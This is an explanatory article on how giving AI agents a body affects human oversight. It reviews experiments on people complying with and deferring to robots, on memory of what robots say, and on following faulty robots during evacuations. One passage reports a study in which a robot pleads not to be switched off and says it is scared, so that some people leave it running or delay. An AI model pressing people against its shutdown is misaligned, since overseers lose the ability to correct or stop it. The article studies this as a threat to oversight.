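# Human oversight of AI agents with and without bodies

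## What oversight consists of and what a body could change

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking its own actions. Human oversight of an agent means watching it, noticing when it goes wrong, deciding whether to step in, and stepping in soon enough to matter. The agent may appear to its overseer as text only, a voice, an avatar (a face or figure on a screen), or a robot. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems in high-risk uses, and the engineers who build these systems must decide what the overseer will see and hear. It is not obvious whether giving an agent a body helps people oversee it.

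Suppose an AI agent plans a pump replacement on line 5 of a water-treatment works and gets one step wrong by telling the technician to open the drain valve on line 6, which is still under pressure. The instruction could appear as text on a tablet, or be spoken by an avatar on the tablet that looks out at the technician, or by a robot that stands by the pipes and points at the valve. The wording and the mistake are the same in each case. The robot's pointing may well help, because it draws the technician's eye to the valve and the pressure gauge above it, which reads far above zero. It may also do harm, because a robot that stands there and points looks as if it knows the plant, and the technician may need more nerve to contradict it than to ignore a line of text.

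### The four steps

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and then watch the effect of their intervention. Under the paper's definition, someone must hold the oversight role deliberately, but that person can also use the system, as the technician does. A body could affect every step of the loop, making some easier and others harder.

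Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems. A robot's movements can reveal some of its plans, as when it turns towards the wrong pipe before touching anything. But the agent's confidence in its plan, or the outdated drawing from which it took the valve number, is as invisible in a robot as in a chatbot. Text has an advantage over speech because the technician can reread it and compare it with the work order.

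To notice an error, the overseer has to pick out the right cue and read it correctly. Pointing shows which piece of metal the robot means by "line 6", which makes a mismatch easier to catch. But a robot's face draws the technician's attention away from the gauge.

The overseer then decides whether to intervene. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived costs of errors and of interventions among the factors that shape an overseer's judgement, and a body could plausibly change the perceived cost of intervening. Telling a humanlike figure that it is wrong may feel rude, even to someone who knows it has no feelings, while cancelling a line of text carries no such social discomfort.

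Stepping in requires both the means and the time. A person in the room with a robot can reach a stop button, if there is one, but may also be within reach of the robot's arm. There is some evidence that a robot's behaviour can discourage people from switching it off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people spend about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then mentioned that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot running; of the 42 who did not, one did. Those who switched off the pleading robot waited about twice as long before trying as those who heard no plea.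 Whether the robot had earlier chatted about itself or kept to business made no significant difference to the choice. Everyone faced a physical robot, so the experiment doesn't show whether a written plea would have worked as well. Nao had also done nothing wrong, so nobody who left it on was making a mistake. The hesitation is perhaps the more worrying result for oversight, because a correct decision can still come too late.

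*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates four conditions an overseer must meet to be effective: causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access covers watching and noticing, and causal power covers stepping in. Self-control and fitting intentions mostly affect the decision whether to step in. Horstmann's participants knew where the button was and had permission to press it, so whether they did depended only on their willingness.

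Automation complacency, the decline in checking that comes with watching a machine that usually works, can weaken oversight whether or not the agent has a body. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that automation turns operators from active controllers into passive supervisors of systems that rarely fail, and that they become worse at predicting what the system will do and at taking in new information. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that people who take back control when automation fails can be slower or less accurate than people who did the task without automated support. It also cites a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues in which more automation was associated with a lighter workload and better routine performance, but also with a weaker grasp of the situation and worse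 takeovers. A text-only agent that has been right five hundred times in a row could produce all of these effects. A fair test of whether a body affects oversight therefore has to give every version of the agent the same record of reliability, and a ten-minute session is probably too short to show much complacency with any version.

### Presence, human-likeness and the power to act

"Embodiment", the usual word for having a body, covers a good deal. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, go through six different notions of it from earlier work, some of which concern living organisms more than machines. For oversight, three components matter, and they come apart easily:

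- Physical presence is being in the same room as the person, as opposed to being shown on a screen.
- Human-likeness is how far the agent looks, sounds or moves like a person.
- The power to act is the ability to change something in the world without a person carrying out the step.

An agent's power to act is separate from how humanlike or physically present it is. A driverless car has great power to act but no face, and an avatar with a face may control nothing. Many social robots are present and fairly humanlike, yet Deng and colleagues note that they entertain, inform or coach rather than do physical labour. Even a hand with separately moving fingers is useful on such a robot because it can gesture. The text-only agent at the water works could open the valve itself if someone connected it to the valve's motor.

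| Agent | Physically present? | Humanlike? | Can act on the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only adviser | No | Only in its language | No |
| Text-only agent wired to a valve motor | No | Only in its language | Yes |
| Avatar that gives advice | No | Yes | No |
| Small humanoid that talks and gestures | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Driverless car | To a safety driver, yes; to remote staff, no | No | Yes |

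As the car's row shows, whether an agent is present depends on who is overseeing it. The car is present to the person behind the wheel but not to someone watching its cameras from an office.

These distinctions matter when interpreting experiments. A study that compares a humanoid robot in the room with a chatbot changes both presence and human-likeness, usually adds a voice, and often adds some power to act. If people behave differently, the study can't show which change caused it. The power to act also changes the overseer's task, because an overseer can read a draft at leisure before it goes out but has perhaps a second or two to stop a robot arm.

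Human-likeness combines many social cues that designers give to robots, such as voices, faces, gestures and styles of speech. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot* (Xu, Chen and You, 2023) pooled experiments on these cues in two meta-analyses, one of 25 effects on people's sense that they were dealing with a social being (2,498 participants) and the other of 44 effects on trust (4,147 participants). The effects were small overall, but medium to large for faces and movement. These results give designers a rough idea of which cues to work on if they want people to trust a robot more, but don't show whether people should trust it more.

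### Two hypotheses

The hopeful view is that a body helps the overseer understand the agent. Gaze, posture and movement give the overseer more evidence about what the agent is doing, which makes its errors easier to tell from its correct actions.

The worry is that overseers would defer more to an agent with a body, accepting its judgement in place of their own. They would let more of its errors through while being no better at noticing them.

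Deng and colleagues review work on what roboticists call the embodiment hypothesis, the claim that a physical body measurably affects how people perceive and perform in social interactions. Both views are consistent with this hypothesis, so it is too broad to help an overseer. People also defer to AI that has no body. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI classifier to sort 249,834 conversations with the text assistant Claude. People used the output unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those with the highest stakes, and reworked it far more often. But reworking fell back from 60% on consequential tasks to 52% on the highest-stakes ones, and Shao and colleagues worry that oversight may weaken where it matters most. Any claim that a robot makes people defer has to be that they defer more than this sort of baseline.

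The usual reason for expecting more deference is the theory that computers are social actors, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their collaborators developed in the 1990s. It holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues, even when they know better. In the classic 1994 test, a computer tutored people and then praised its own teaching. Ten people rated the tutor on that same computer and gave it 5.6 on average, while ten who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5, as if the first group were sparing its feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and got an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, but allows that people today may assume the two computers share data and so have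 been polite to both. If novelty is the cause, people may still respond socially to robots, but may stop as robots become familiar. People already seem to be losing some of this habit with text agents. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a finding that politeness towards AI fades during an exchange, and faster than it does between people. The classic experiment also tested only whether people spare a machine's feelings, not whether they follow its orders, as the deference hypothesis predicts.

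### Telling them apart

The two hypotheses predict different patterns of mistakes, and signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can tell them apart. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed applying it to human oversight. The theory assumes that each of the agent's actions seems wrong to the overseer to some degree. Wrong actions seem more wrong on average, but some errors look fine and some correct actions look odd. The overseer steps in whenever an action seems wrong enough to pass a certain threshold.

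Two numbers describe such an overseer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from wrong actions and the average impression from correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A higher c means that the overseer wants more evidence and steps in less often. Both come from two observable shares, H, the share of errors caught, and F, the share of correct actions wrongly stopped:

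d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. (The formulas assume that both kinds of impression follow normal curves of equal width, which is a simplification.)

Suppose the agent at the water works takes 100 actions, 20 of them wrong. With text, the overseer catches 14 of the errors and wrongly stops 8 of the 80 correct actions. The hit rate H is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.10, so sensitivity is d′ = 0.524 + 1.282, or about 1.81, and the criterion is c = −(0.524 − 1.282)/2, or about 0.38. The table adds two invented outcomes for the same agent with a body.

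| | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct actions stopped (of 80) | d′ | c | Right calls (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 14 | 8 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Body that only raises deference | 10 | 3 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 87 |
| Body that improves understanding | 17 | 8 | 2.32 | 0.12 | 89 |

In the deference case, sensitivity hardly changes (the small drop comes from using whole numbers of actions), while the criterion more than doubles. The overseer can tell good actions from bad as well as before but is more reluctant to object. The number of right calls (last column) rises by one, because the overseer misses four more errors but objects to five fewer correct actions. Scoring this experiment by accuracy would therefore show a slight benefit from the body, even though the overseer let half the errors through.

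With better understanding, d′ rises to 2.32 and the criterion falls. The overseer's threshold is still 1.28 standard deviations above the average correct action, so the lower criterion does not mean the overseer is more eager to step in. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the average correct action and the average error, and that midpoint has moved up because the errors are now further from the correct actions.

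A body could both improve an overseer's understanding and make the overseer more deferential. An overseer with the improved sensitivity of 2.32 but more reluctance to flag errors (a criterion of 0.89) would catch about 12 of the 20 errors, fewer than with plain text, because the deference would outweigh the gain in understanding.

There is direct evidence that the way advice is presented can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI whose answers were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received a recommendation set their criterion 0.19 lower than those who worked alone, and those who also received an explanation set it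 0.34 lower. A lower criterion meant they were more ready to say the theme was present. People given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation had roughly the same criterion as those who worked alone. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. The study involved no robot or avatar, so it shows only that this kind of shift happens and that accuracy scores can miss it.

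Many robot experiments do not collect the data this method needs. A study in which the robot gives only bad instructions provides H but not F, and calculating either number requires both. Small samples also make the estimates imprecise. For a single overseer and 20 errors, the standard error of d′ in the text case is about 0.35, so one person's rise from 1.81 to 2.32 could easily be due to chance.

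### What a trust questionnaire misses

It would be much simpler to ask people how much they trust the agent, and many studies do, but both hypotheses can produce the same answer. An overseer who has become deferential will report more trust, and so may one who can now see what the agent is doing and finds its actions mostly sensible. Trust scores can rise in both cases, even though the first overseer catches fewer errors and the second catches more.

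What people report can also differ from what they do. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or giving away information. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with most of the requests. A questionnaire alone would have missed this compliance. The paper also mentions a staged emergency in which people tended to follow a robot that had already malfunctioned.

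Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was justified. Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an agent and how reliable the agent is. Overtrust is one kind of mismatch, but undertrust is also common. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a general finding that as automated diagnosis becomes more reliable, people rely on it more, but by less than the improvement warrants, so they fall further short of the best level of reliance. An overseer of a very reliable machine may therefore need to defer to it a little more.

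Signal detection theory can put a number on this. The best criterion depends on how often the agent errs and on what each kind of mistake costs:

best c = ln[(correct actions ÷ wrong actions) × (cost of a wrongful stop ÷ cost of a missed error)] / d′

If a wrongful stop and a missed error are equally bad, the overseer of the water-works agent, with 80 correct actions to 20 wrong ones and a d′ of 1.81, should hold a criterion of about 0.77. The text overseer's criterion of 0.38 therefore leads to too many stops, which is why deference raised accuracy slightly. But opening a pressurised valve is surely worse than a needless pause. If it is ten times worse, the best criterion drops to about −0.51, far below any in the table. With the same ten-to-one weighting, the best criterion for an agent that errs once in a hundred actions is about 1.27. A body that moved the overseer's criterion from 0.38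 to 0.89 would bring it closer to the best value for the more reliable agent, but further from the best value for the original one.

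## Following a robot's requests in person and over video

If physical presence makes people more deferential, they should comply with more of a robot's dubious requests in person than over video. Comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on live video is a fairly clean test, because its face, voice and script stay the same and only its physical presence changes. In experiments of this kind, people were more likely to follow one odd instruction when the robot was present, but its presence had a weak and uncertain effect on how long they continued a tedious task. None of the participants had the job of overseeing the robot, so their compliance is only indirect evidence about oversight.

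### Putting books in the bin

In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on video. Each task tested one aspect of the interaction: greeting, cooperation, trust or personal space. In the trust task, the robot gave the unusual instruction to put books in the bin.

People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it whether or not it was present. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to follow the unusual instruction and kept a greater distance from it. Video hides depth, so people watching it might have been unsure what the robot was pointing at. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, report that a further group saw the live video from the front and a second feed from above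 on another screen, which made up for the missing depth. The same tendencies appeared in that comparison, so unclear pointing probably doesn't explain the result.

The extra distance is harder to interpret because it could reflect politeness, as it does between people, or caution around a machine with moving arms. Either could make someone reluctant to argue with a robot, but a barrier between the person and the robot would reduce only the caution.

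In signal detection terms, refusing the odd instruction catches an error (if it is one), and refusing an ordinary request is a false alarm. The robot's presence lowered the share of errors caught, while false alarms were presumably rare in both conditions, since people cooperated so readily. This looks like deference, in which people in the room noticed the oddness and went along anyway, but the robot may instead have absorbed so much of their attention that the instruction seemed less odd. A short experiment can't separate these explanations, because it can't distinguish a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, and that difference alone would change sensitivity (d′) by 0.76 and the response criterion (c) by 0.38.

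### A coach that asks for more practice

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) measured how long people kept practising a hard task after asking to stop. The task was to find hostile vehicles among decoys in low-resolution radar images. After each image, a coach called Alex announced how many targets the person had found. People believed they were practising for a test with a pass mark of 850 points, but the test was fictitious. After every 25 images, the screen showed them a made-up score just above the pass mark.

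The first four times someone pressed the button to move on to the test, the coach urged them to continue practicing. Its wording was adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter urged volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The coach's first prompt was a polite request. In the fourth, it said that the person's performance was sufficient but called more practice "absolutely essential". A fifth press ended the session. Compliance time was the time from the first press to the fifth.

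Study 1 used three coaches: a woman from the research team, a Nao, and a Roomba (a robot vacuum cleaner) with a printed shell over its controls and a camera on top. Each coach was either beside the participant or on live video from the next room. All three followed the same script and ignored any question it didn't cover. The robots shared one synthetic voice. Haring and colleagues recruited 74 people on a university campus and analysed data from 60, ten for each coach in each setting.

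Every coach in Study 2 was physically in the room. The study added Baxter, a mechanical-looking humanoid about six feet tall, because the Nao and the Roomba might have been too small and cute to carry authority. The 91 people in the analysis were cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who have learned to follow a chain of command.

| Coach | Human-likeness of its appearance (0–100) | Study 1: minutes of compliance (images inspected) | Study 2: minutes of compliance (images inspected) |
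|---|---|---|---|
| Human | n/a | 21.5 (86) | 27.6 (121) |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 (28) | 8.8 (29) |
| Baxter | 27 | not used | 7.8 (33) |
| Modified Roomba | under 1 (estimate) | 9.8 (32) | 11.4 (42) |

People gave the human coach more than twice as much extra time as they gave any robot. Human-likeness made no significant difference among the robots, and people gave the Roomba slightly more time than the Nao in both studies. Baxter's size didn't lead people to give it more time either. Cadets gave the robots about as much time as civilians did, roughly nine minutes compared with ten. They gave the human coach more time, but she was a fourth-year cadet and most of them were in their first year, so she had a standing that no robot had.

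The robots shared a voice and a script, so comparing them shows only the effect of appearance. A robot that also talked and reacted like a person might have done better. Haring and colleagues suggest trying robots or avatars that look fully human, which might bring compliance closer to the human coach's level.

The coach's physical presence had a weaker effect than the researchers expected. Averaged over the three coaches in Study 1, people complied for 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 minutes when it was on video. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.054), but was significant when the analysis controlled for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop (p = 0.047). Presence had no significant effect on the number of images people inspected.

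Four extra minutes is an increase of about a third, which would matter in many workplaces, so "weak" may not be quite the right word for this result. But the experiment measured the difference very imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about zero to eight minutes. The estimate also includes the human coach, who supplied a third of the data, so it doesn't purely measure the effect of a robot's presence. With ten people per cell, the study had little chance of showing whether presence mattered more for robots than for the human.

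Haring and colleagues also excluded seven people who didn't finish within the hour, which may have affected the results. Anyone who kept obeying the coach was likely to run out of time, so the excluded group may have included some of the most compliant participants.

Even so, people kept practising for ten minutes at the Roomba's request, which is long given that they had practised for only about nine minutes before first asking to stop. People with robot coaches roughly doubled their practice time. They were about as accurate during the extra practice as people with a human coach, so they were still making an effort. Only two of the 60 people in Study 1 went straight through all the prompts without practising more, and both had the Roomba. But the study didn't test people with no coach or with only a voice as coach, and Haring and colleagues suggest both for later work. An on-screen message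 telling people to keep practising might have had much the same effect.

### Why presence mattered more for the books

In both experiments, people complied more when the robot was in the room, and the results differed mainly in the size of the effect. Some of that difference may be due to chance. With 30 people in each group, a study like Study 1 would fail to detect a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

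The requests also differed in how much resistance they met. Putting books in the bin is strange, so a person has to overcome some doubt to do it. The coach's request was tedious but sensible. Earlier research on the radar task had found that people need several hundred images to master it, and these participants had seen about 23 when they first asked to stop. Their scores were only just above the pass mark. Someone who believed in the test had good reason to take the advice, whoever or wherever the coach was. Physical presence may matter mostly when people would otherwise refuse, because people who are already willing to comply don't face the awkwardness of refusing.

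Refusing the robot with the books also meant leaving its instruction undone while it stood there, whereas people could refuse the coach by pressing a button on a computer, without having to face the coach. Haring and colleagues mention that some participants talked back to the robot, sometimes in strong language, so evidently not everyone was too polite to object.

The experiments also measured compliance differently. The book task recorded whether a person followed one instruction. The coaching task added up minutes across four prompts, which depended on the coach's influence, how keen the person was to pass the test, and how soon they tried the button again. In Study 1, more conscientious people complied with the robots for longer (a correlation of 0.37), so the total time may partly reflect diligence, though this correlation disappeared among the cadets. A yes-or-no measure is cruder,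 but it is closer to what an overseer does when deciding whether to allow an action.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) ran a series of obedience experiments with a tedious task. They found no effect from the robot's embodiment or from whether people thought it was autonomous or remote-controlled. About half of the participants carried on under a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers suspect that a robot's perceived authority matters more than its body. In an experiment by Yamato and colleagues, a rabbit on a screen and a small robot rabbit each recommended names for colours. The on-screen rabbit had more influence on people's choices, although people felt closer to the robot.

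### The robot's request or the experimenter's

A person who puts books in the bin at a robot's request may not be deferring to the robot. An experimenter set up the room, supplied the books and presumably decided what the robot would say, so the person can reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants the books thrown away, or at least won't mind. If that is why they comply, they have judged the situation correctly and complying is not a mistake.

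In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, all but three participants agreed to hit a robot when a researcher asked, and 44 of them got up from their seats without protest. Their reasons varied, which a count of who complied would not have shown. Some pointed to the influence of authority, and some said that hitting the robot seemed a necessary part of the experiment. Others were curious to see how a "shatterproof" robot would break, or just wanted to smash something.

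The experimenter's authority is a good explanation of why people comply with odd requests in laboratories, but it doesn't by itself explain why they comply more when the robot is present, because the same experimenter was in charge when the robot was on a screen. Presence must have added something, possibly a stronger impression that the experimenter meant the instruction. People might think a strange request is a fault when it comes over video, but part of the plan when it comes from a robot in the room. In that case, presence would have changed what they believed about the experimenter, and it wouldn't increase compliance in this way for a robot working alone in a factory.

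An earlier obedience experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two sources of authority. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) put either a human or a robot in charge of a very dull session. Two of the researchers, James Young and Derek Cormier, describe the experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants had to change the extensions of image files by hand for up to 80 minutes. The researchers told them twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave whenever they liked, but when they tried to, the experimenter urged them more and more firmly to continue. An actor in a lab coat played the human experimenter, and 86% of people obeyed him to the end, compared with 46% who obeyed the robot, a 58-centimetre Nao with a childlike voice.

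Many people argued with the Nao or offered it compromises, then went on renaming files. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken. This is closer to a failure of oversight than anything in the coaching study, because these people suspected a fault, knew they could leave and still obeyed. But they were volunteers in a university study who believed they were supplying data for a machine-learning system. They had also heard that the session was helping the engineering department test the robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. Putting up with the robot's odd behaviour may have seemed like part of helping. The researchers say people may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person.

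Studies that directly varied the robot's authority have produced conflicting results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarises two. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have greater authority than the experimenter, while Saunderson and Nejat found that people complied more with a robot that had no authority.

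Having a robot make its request after the experiment seems to be over can help separate the request from the experimenter. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a computer task and were told that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a short or a tall robot came in carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill out a 300-question questionnaire. The researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. Participants were free to refuse and had apparently finished with the experimenter, but they were still in the laboratory, waiting for the people who ran it to give them their credits.

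As Robohub reports, Serena Booth placed a remote-controlled wheeled robot outside Harvard student residences that require a keycard and had it ask passers-by to let it in. People who were alone did so in 19% of trials. When the robot started inside and asked to be let out, 40% helped. Letting an unknown machine through a locked door is a security lapse, and with no experimenter in sight, the students had less reason to assume that somebody had approved it. The robot was always physically present, so the study can't show whether a request over an intercom would have worked as well.

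The switch-off experiment by Horstmann and colleagues removes the ambiguity in another way, because the plea to stay on came from the robot alone. Participants who left it on weren't obviously carrying out the experimenter's wishes. A robot's plea can therefore influence people by itself, at least when the experimenter leaves the choice open.

In a better test of deference, the experimenter would give a clear rule and the robot would then contradict it. At the water works, the rule might be never to open a valve on a line under pressure. Participants would receive the same bad instruction from a robot in the room, from the robot on video and in writing, mixed in with many good ones. Afterwards, the researchers would ask them whose wishes they thought they were following. Participants would also need to know that catching bad instructions was their job. People who help a robot move books have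 no such duty, so their compliance shows more about how readily they cooperate than about how well they would oversee a robot.

### Remembering less of what the robot said

A robot's presence could also weaken oversight by distracting people from what it says, even if it doesn't make them more obedient. In *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot* (Powers, Kiesler and colleagues, 2007), 113 people talked about their health habits with either a nursing robot about 1.35 metres tall or an animated character modelled on it. The robot was either in the room or projected life-size on a large screen from another room. The character appeared on either a monitor or the large screen. The agent always spoke aloud, and people typed their replies.

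| | Character on monitor | Character on large screen | Robot on video | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 19 | 38 | 37 |
| Activities recalled | 2.5 (both versions together) | 2.5 (both versions together) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Words about their own bad behaviour | 28.6 | 22.6 | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Rating of competence | 4.70 | 4.69 | 5.05 | 5.34 |
| Rating of trustworthiness | 3.64 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 4.33 |

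To test memory, Powers and colleagues asked people what the robot had said people do to keep their minds active. It had mentioned crosswords, arithmetic, games such as chess and reading for pleasure. People recalled the fewest of these from the robot in the room, more from the same robot on video, and the most from the animated character. Conversations with the robot lasted just under 14 minutes both in person and on video, so the people in the room had as much time to take things in. Powers and colleagues suggest that they may have been distracted because they were enjoying themselves more.

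People wrote less about their own bad behaviour to the robots than to the drawn character, but whether the robot was in the room made no significant difference. So although the memory result is evidence about physical presence, the disclosure result reflects some other difference between a robot and a drawn character. An operator who has to tell a robot about their own mistake might be similarly guarded, wherever the robot is.

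The robot had little more influence on behaviour in person than on video. People who had talked to it in person showed only a non-significant tendency towards stronger intentions to exercise, floss and so on than those who saw it on video. When the researchers offered everyone a bowl of snack bars, the groups did not differ in the calories they ate. People who met the robot in person did rate it more highly as a conversational partner and find its advice more helpful, but they remembered less of what it had told them. For an overseer, this combination is unfortunate because thinking well of an agent gives them less reason to check it, and remembering less of what it said makes checking harder.

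The memory finding rests on one open-ended question. Some participants, especially in the group with the robot in the room, also weren't fluent in English and had trouble following its synthetic speech. Powers and colleagues adjusted for how well people said they had understood it, but this may not have removed the problem entirely. Other studies hint at a similar drawback. Powers and colleagues cite an experiment by Berry and colleagues in which people liked an animated adviser better than the same adviser as text or voice, but remembered its advice worst. Ghiglino, De Tommaso and colleagues report in *The Presence of a Humanoid Robot Can Be Detrimental to Human Performance* that a humanoid's presence can also hurt performance on an attention task.

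The groups in the health study did equally well on multiple-choice questions. People who had talked to the robot in the room could still recognise what it had said when they saw it written down, even if they couldn't recall it unprompted. But a technician at the water works has to recall unprompted whether the robot said line 5 or line 6, and that kind of memory was worse in people who had talked to the robot in the room.

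## Following a faulty robot out of a building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known case of people following a robot they had reason to doubt. During a staged fire in an office building, all 26 people in the main experiment went where a robot pointed, though half of them had watched it do a simpler job badly minutes earlier. In one of the same group's on-screen simulations, only about half of the people chose a robot again after it had failed them. The experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the robot's body caused the difference. The robot in the main experiment pointed to a real exit, so following it wasn't clearly a mistake.

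### The staged fire

The participants, mostly college students, came to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions. They knew the researchers were testing how well the robot could guide people, but nobody had mentioned an emergency. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it, according to Georgia Tech's own account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* The robot led one group straight to the conference room. It took the other group to the wrong room first and drove round in a circle twice. Each group had 13 people, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* by Wagner, one of the researchers.

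Once each participant was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and using its white arms to point to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 participants took the robot's route, although they could also have left through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

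That count includes only people who left the room and stayed in the study. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that the study started with 30 people, but two never left the room and the researchers removed two others. The groups were also small. Even if a quarter of all people would refuse to follow a robot after guidance that bad, a group of 13 could by chance include none of them.

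A bigger difficulty is that the robot's advice was reasonable. The hallway people had come through was filled with smoke, and the robot pointed them to another exit. Evacuees tend to leave by the door they entered, as Wagner points out, and crowding at such doors can kill; 100 people died in the Station nightclub fire of 2003. A good evacuation robot would therefore often send people to a less familiar exit. The experiment also had no group that faced the smoke without a robot, or with a lit arrow in its place. Most people in such a group would have gone back the way they came out of habit, unless the smoke deterred them.

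### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers then tried three variations on another 16 people, bringing the total to 42. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. Computerworld reports that all five people in this group followed it in the emergency, though its article wrongly states that all 26 people in the main experiment saw the bad guidance. Another five people had an immobilised robot. According to Wagner, most people in the follow-ups followed the robot.

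In the last variation, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Two obeyed, two stayed beside the robot, and the other two presumably left the way they had come in. This is the only one of these tests in which the instruction itself was plainly wrong, and it most resembles the problem an overseer faces. Four of the six failed to get themselves out, but only two obeyed the robot, compared with all 26 people in the main experiment. A difference that large is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. The participants seem to have judged the instruction itself and given little weight to the robot's record.

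Robinette, Li and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes them as saying that the only way they found to stop people following the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself. This is reassuring for oversight because people can notice an absurd instruction when they get it, but worrying because a robot's bad record doesn't make them more wary of a plausible one. The technician at the water works would probably refuse to open a valve marked "do not open", but might not check the line number more carefully after the robot got lost on the way to the pump.

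### The same group's robots on a screen

Earlier simulations gave the researchers good reason to expect that people would abandon a faulty robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online workers find their way out of an office-like maze from a first-person view. The journal received the paper in March 2015, a year before the fire results came out. Before each of two rounds, people chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot either led them directly to the exit, took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight, and it behaved the same way in both rounds.

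In one version, people could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow. After good guidance, 25 of 30 chose the robot again, compared with 42 of 60 after bad guidance. The difference wasn't significant. Only 24 of those 60 said they trusted the robot, so many used a guide they didn't trust. Several said they were curious, or that the robot still did better than they would alone.

The other version announced an emergency, and people "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. This time 29 of 30 people chose the robot again after good guidance, but only 31 of 60 did after bad guidance. Of those 31, 13 gave curiosity as a reason. The type of bad guidance, either taking a long route or never finding the exit, made no difference.

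However, people had to notice the failure first. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers excluded this robot and others whose failures people didn't recognise, so the simulations measured how people respond to obvious failures.

The maze and the staged fire differed in much more than the robot's body. In the maze, people chose a guide before setting off, while in the building the robot was already outside the door, pointing. The maze robot failed at the same task people needed it for next, and they lost a bonus or their simulated life as a result. The physical robot failed at finding a conference room, which delayed people a little. Only the building had real smoke and a real alarm. The samples also differed, as the online workers were about 32 years old on average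 and the people in the building were mostly students.

A later simulation came closer to the staged fire. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner had 480 online workers follow a robot through a virtual office to a meeting room. The robot either went directly there or made an unnecessary figure of eight on the way. An emergency then began, with a 40-second countdown. The robot either led people towards an exit or stood still and pointed to another robot further along. For half the participants, a crowd ran the other way. The table gives the results without the crowd, alongside those of the maze and the fire.

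| Test | Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, bonus at stake | Screen | 83% | 70% |
| Maze, emergency | Screen | 97% | 52% |
| Office, robot leads the way | Screen | 75% | 60% |
| Office, robot points to another robot | Screen | 27% | 19% |
| Staged fire | Real building | 100% | 100% |

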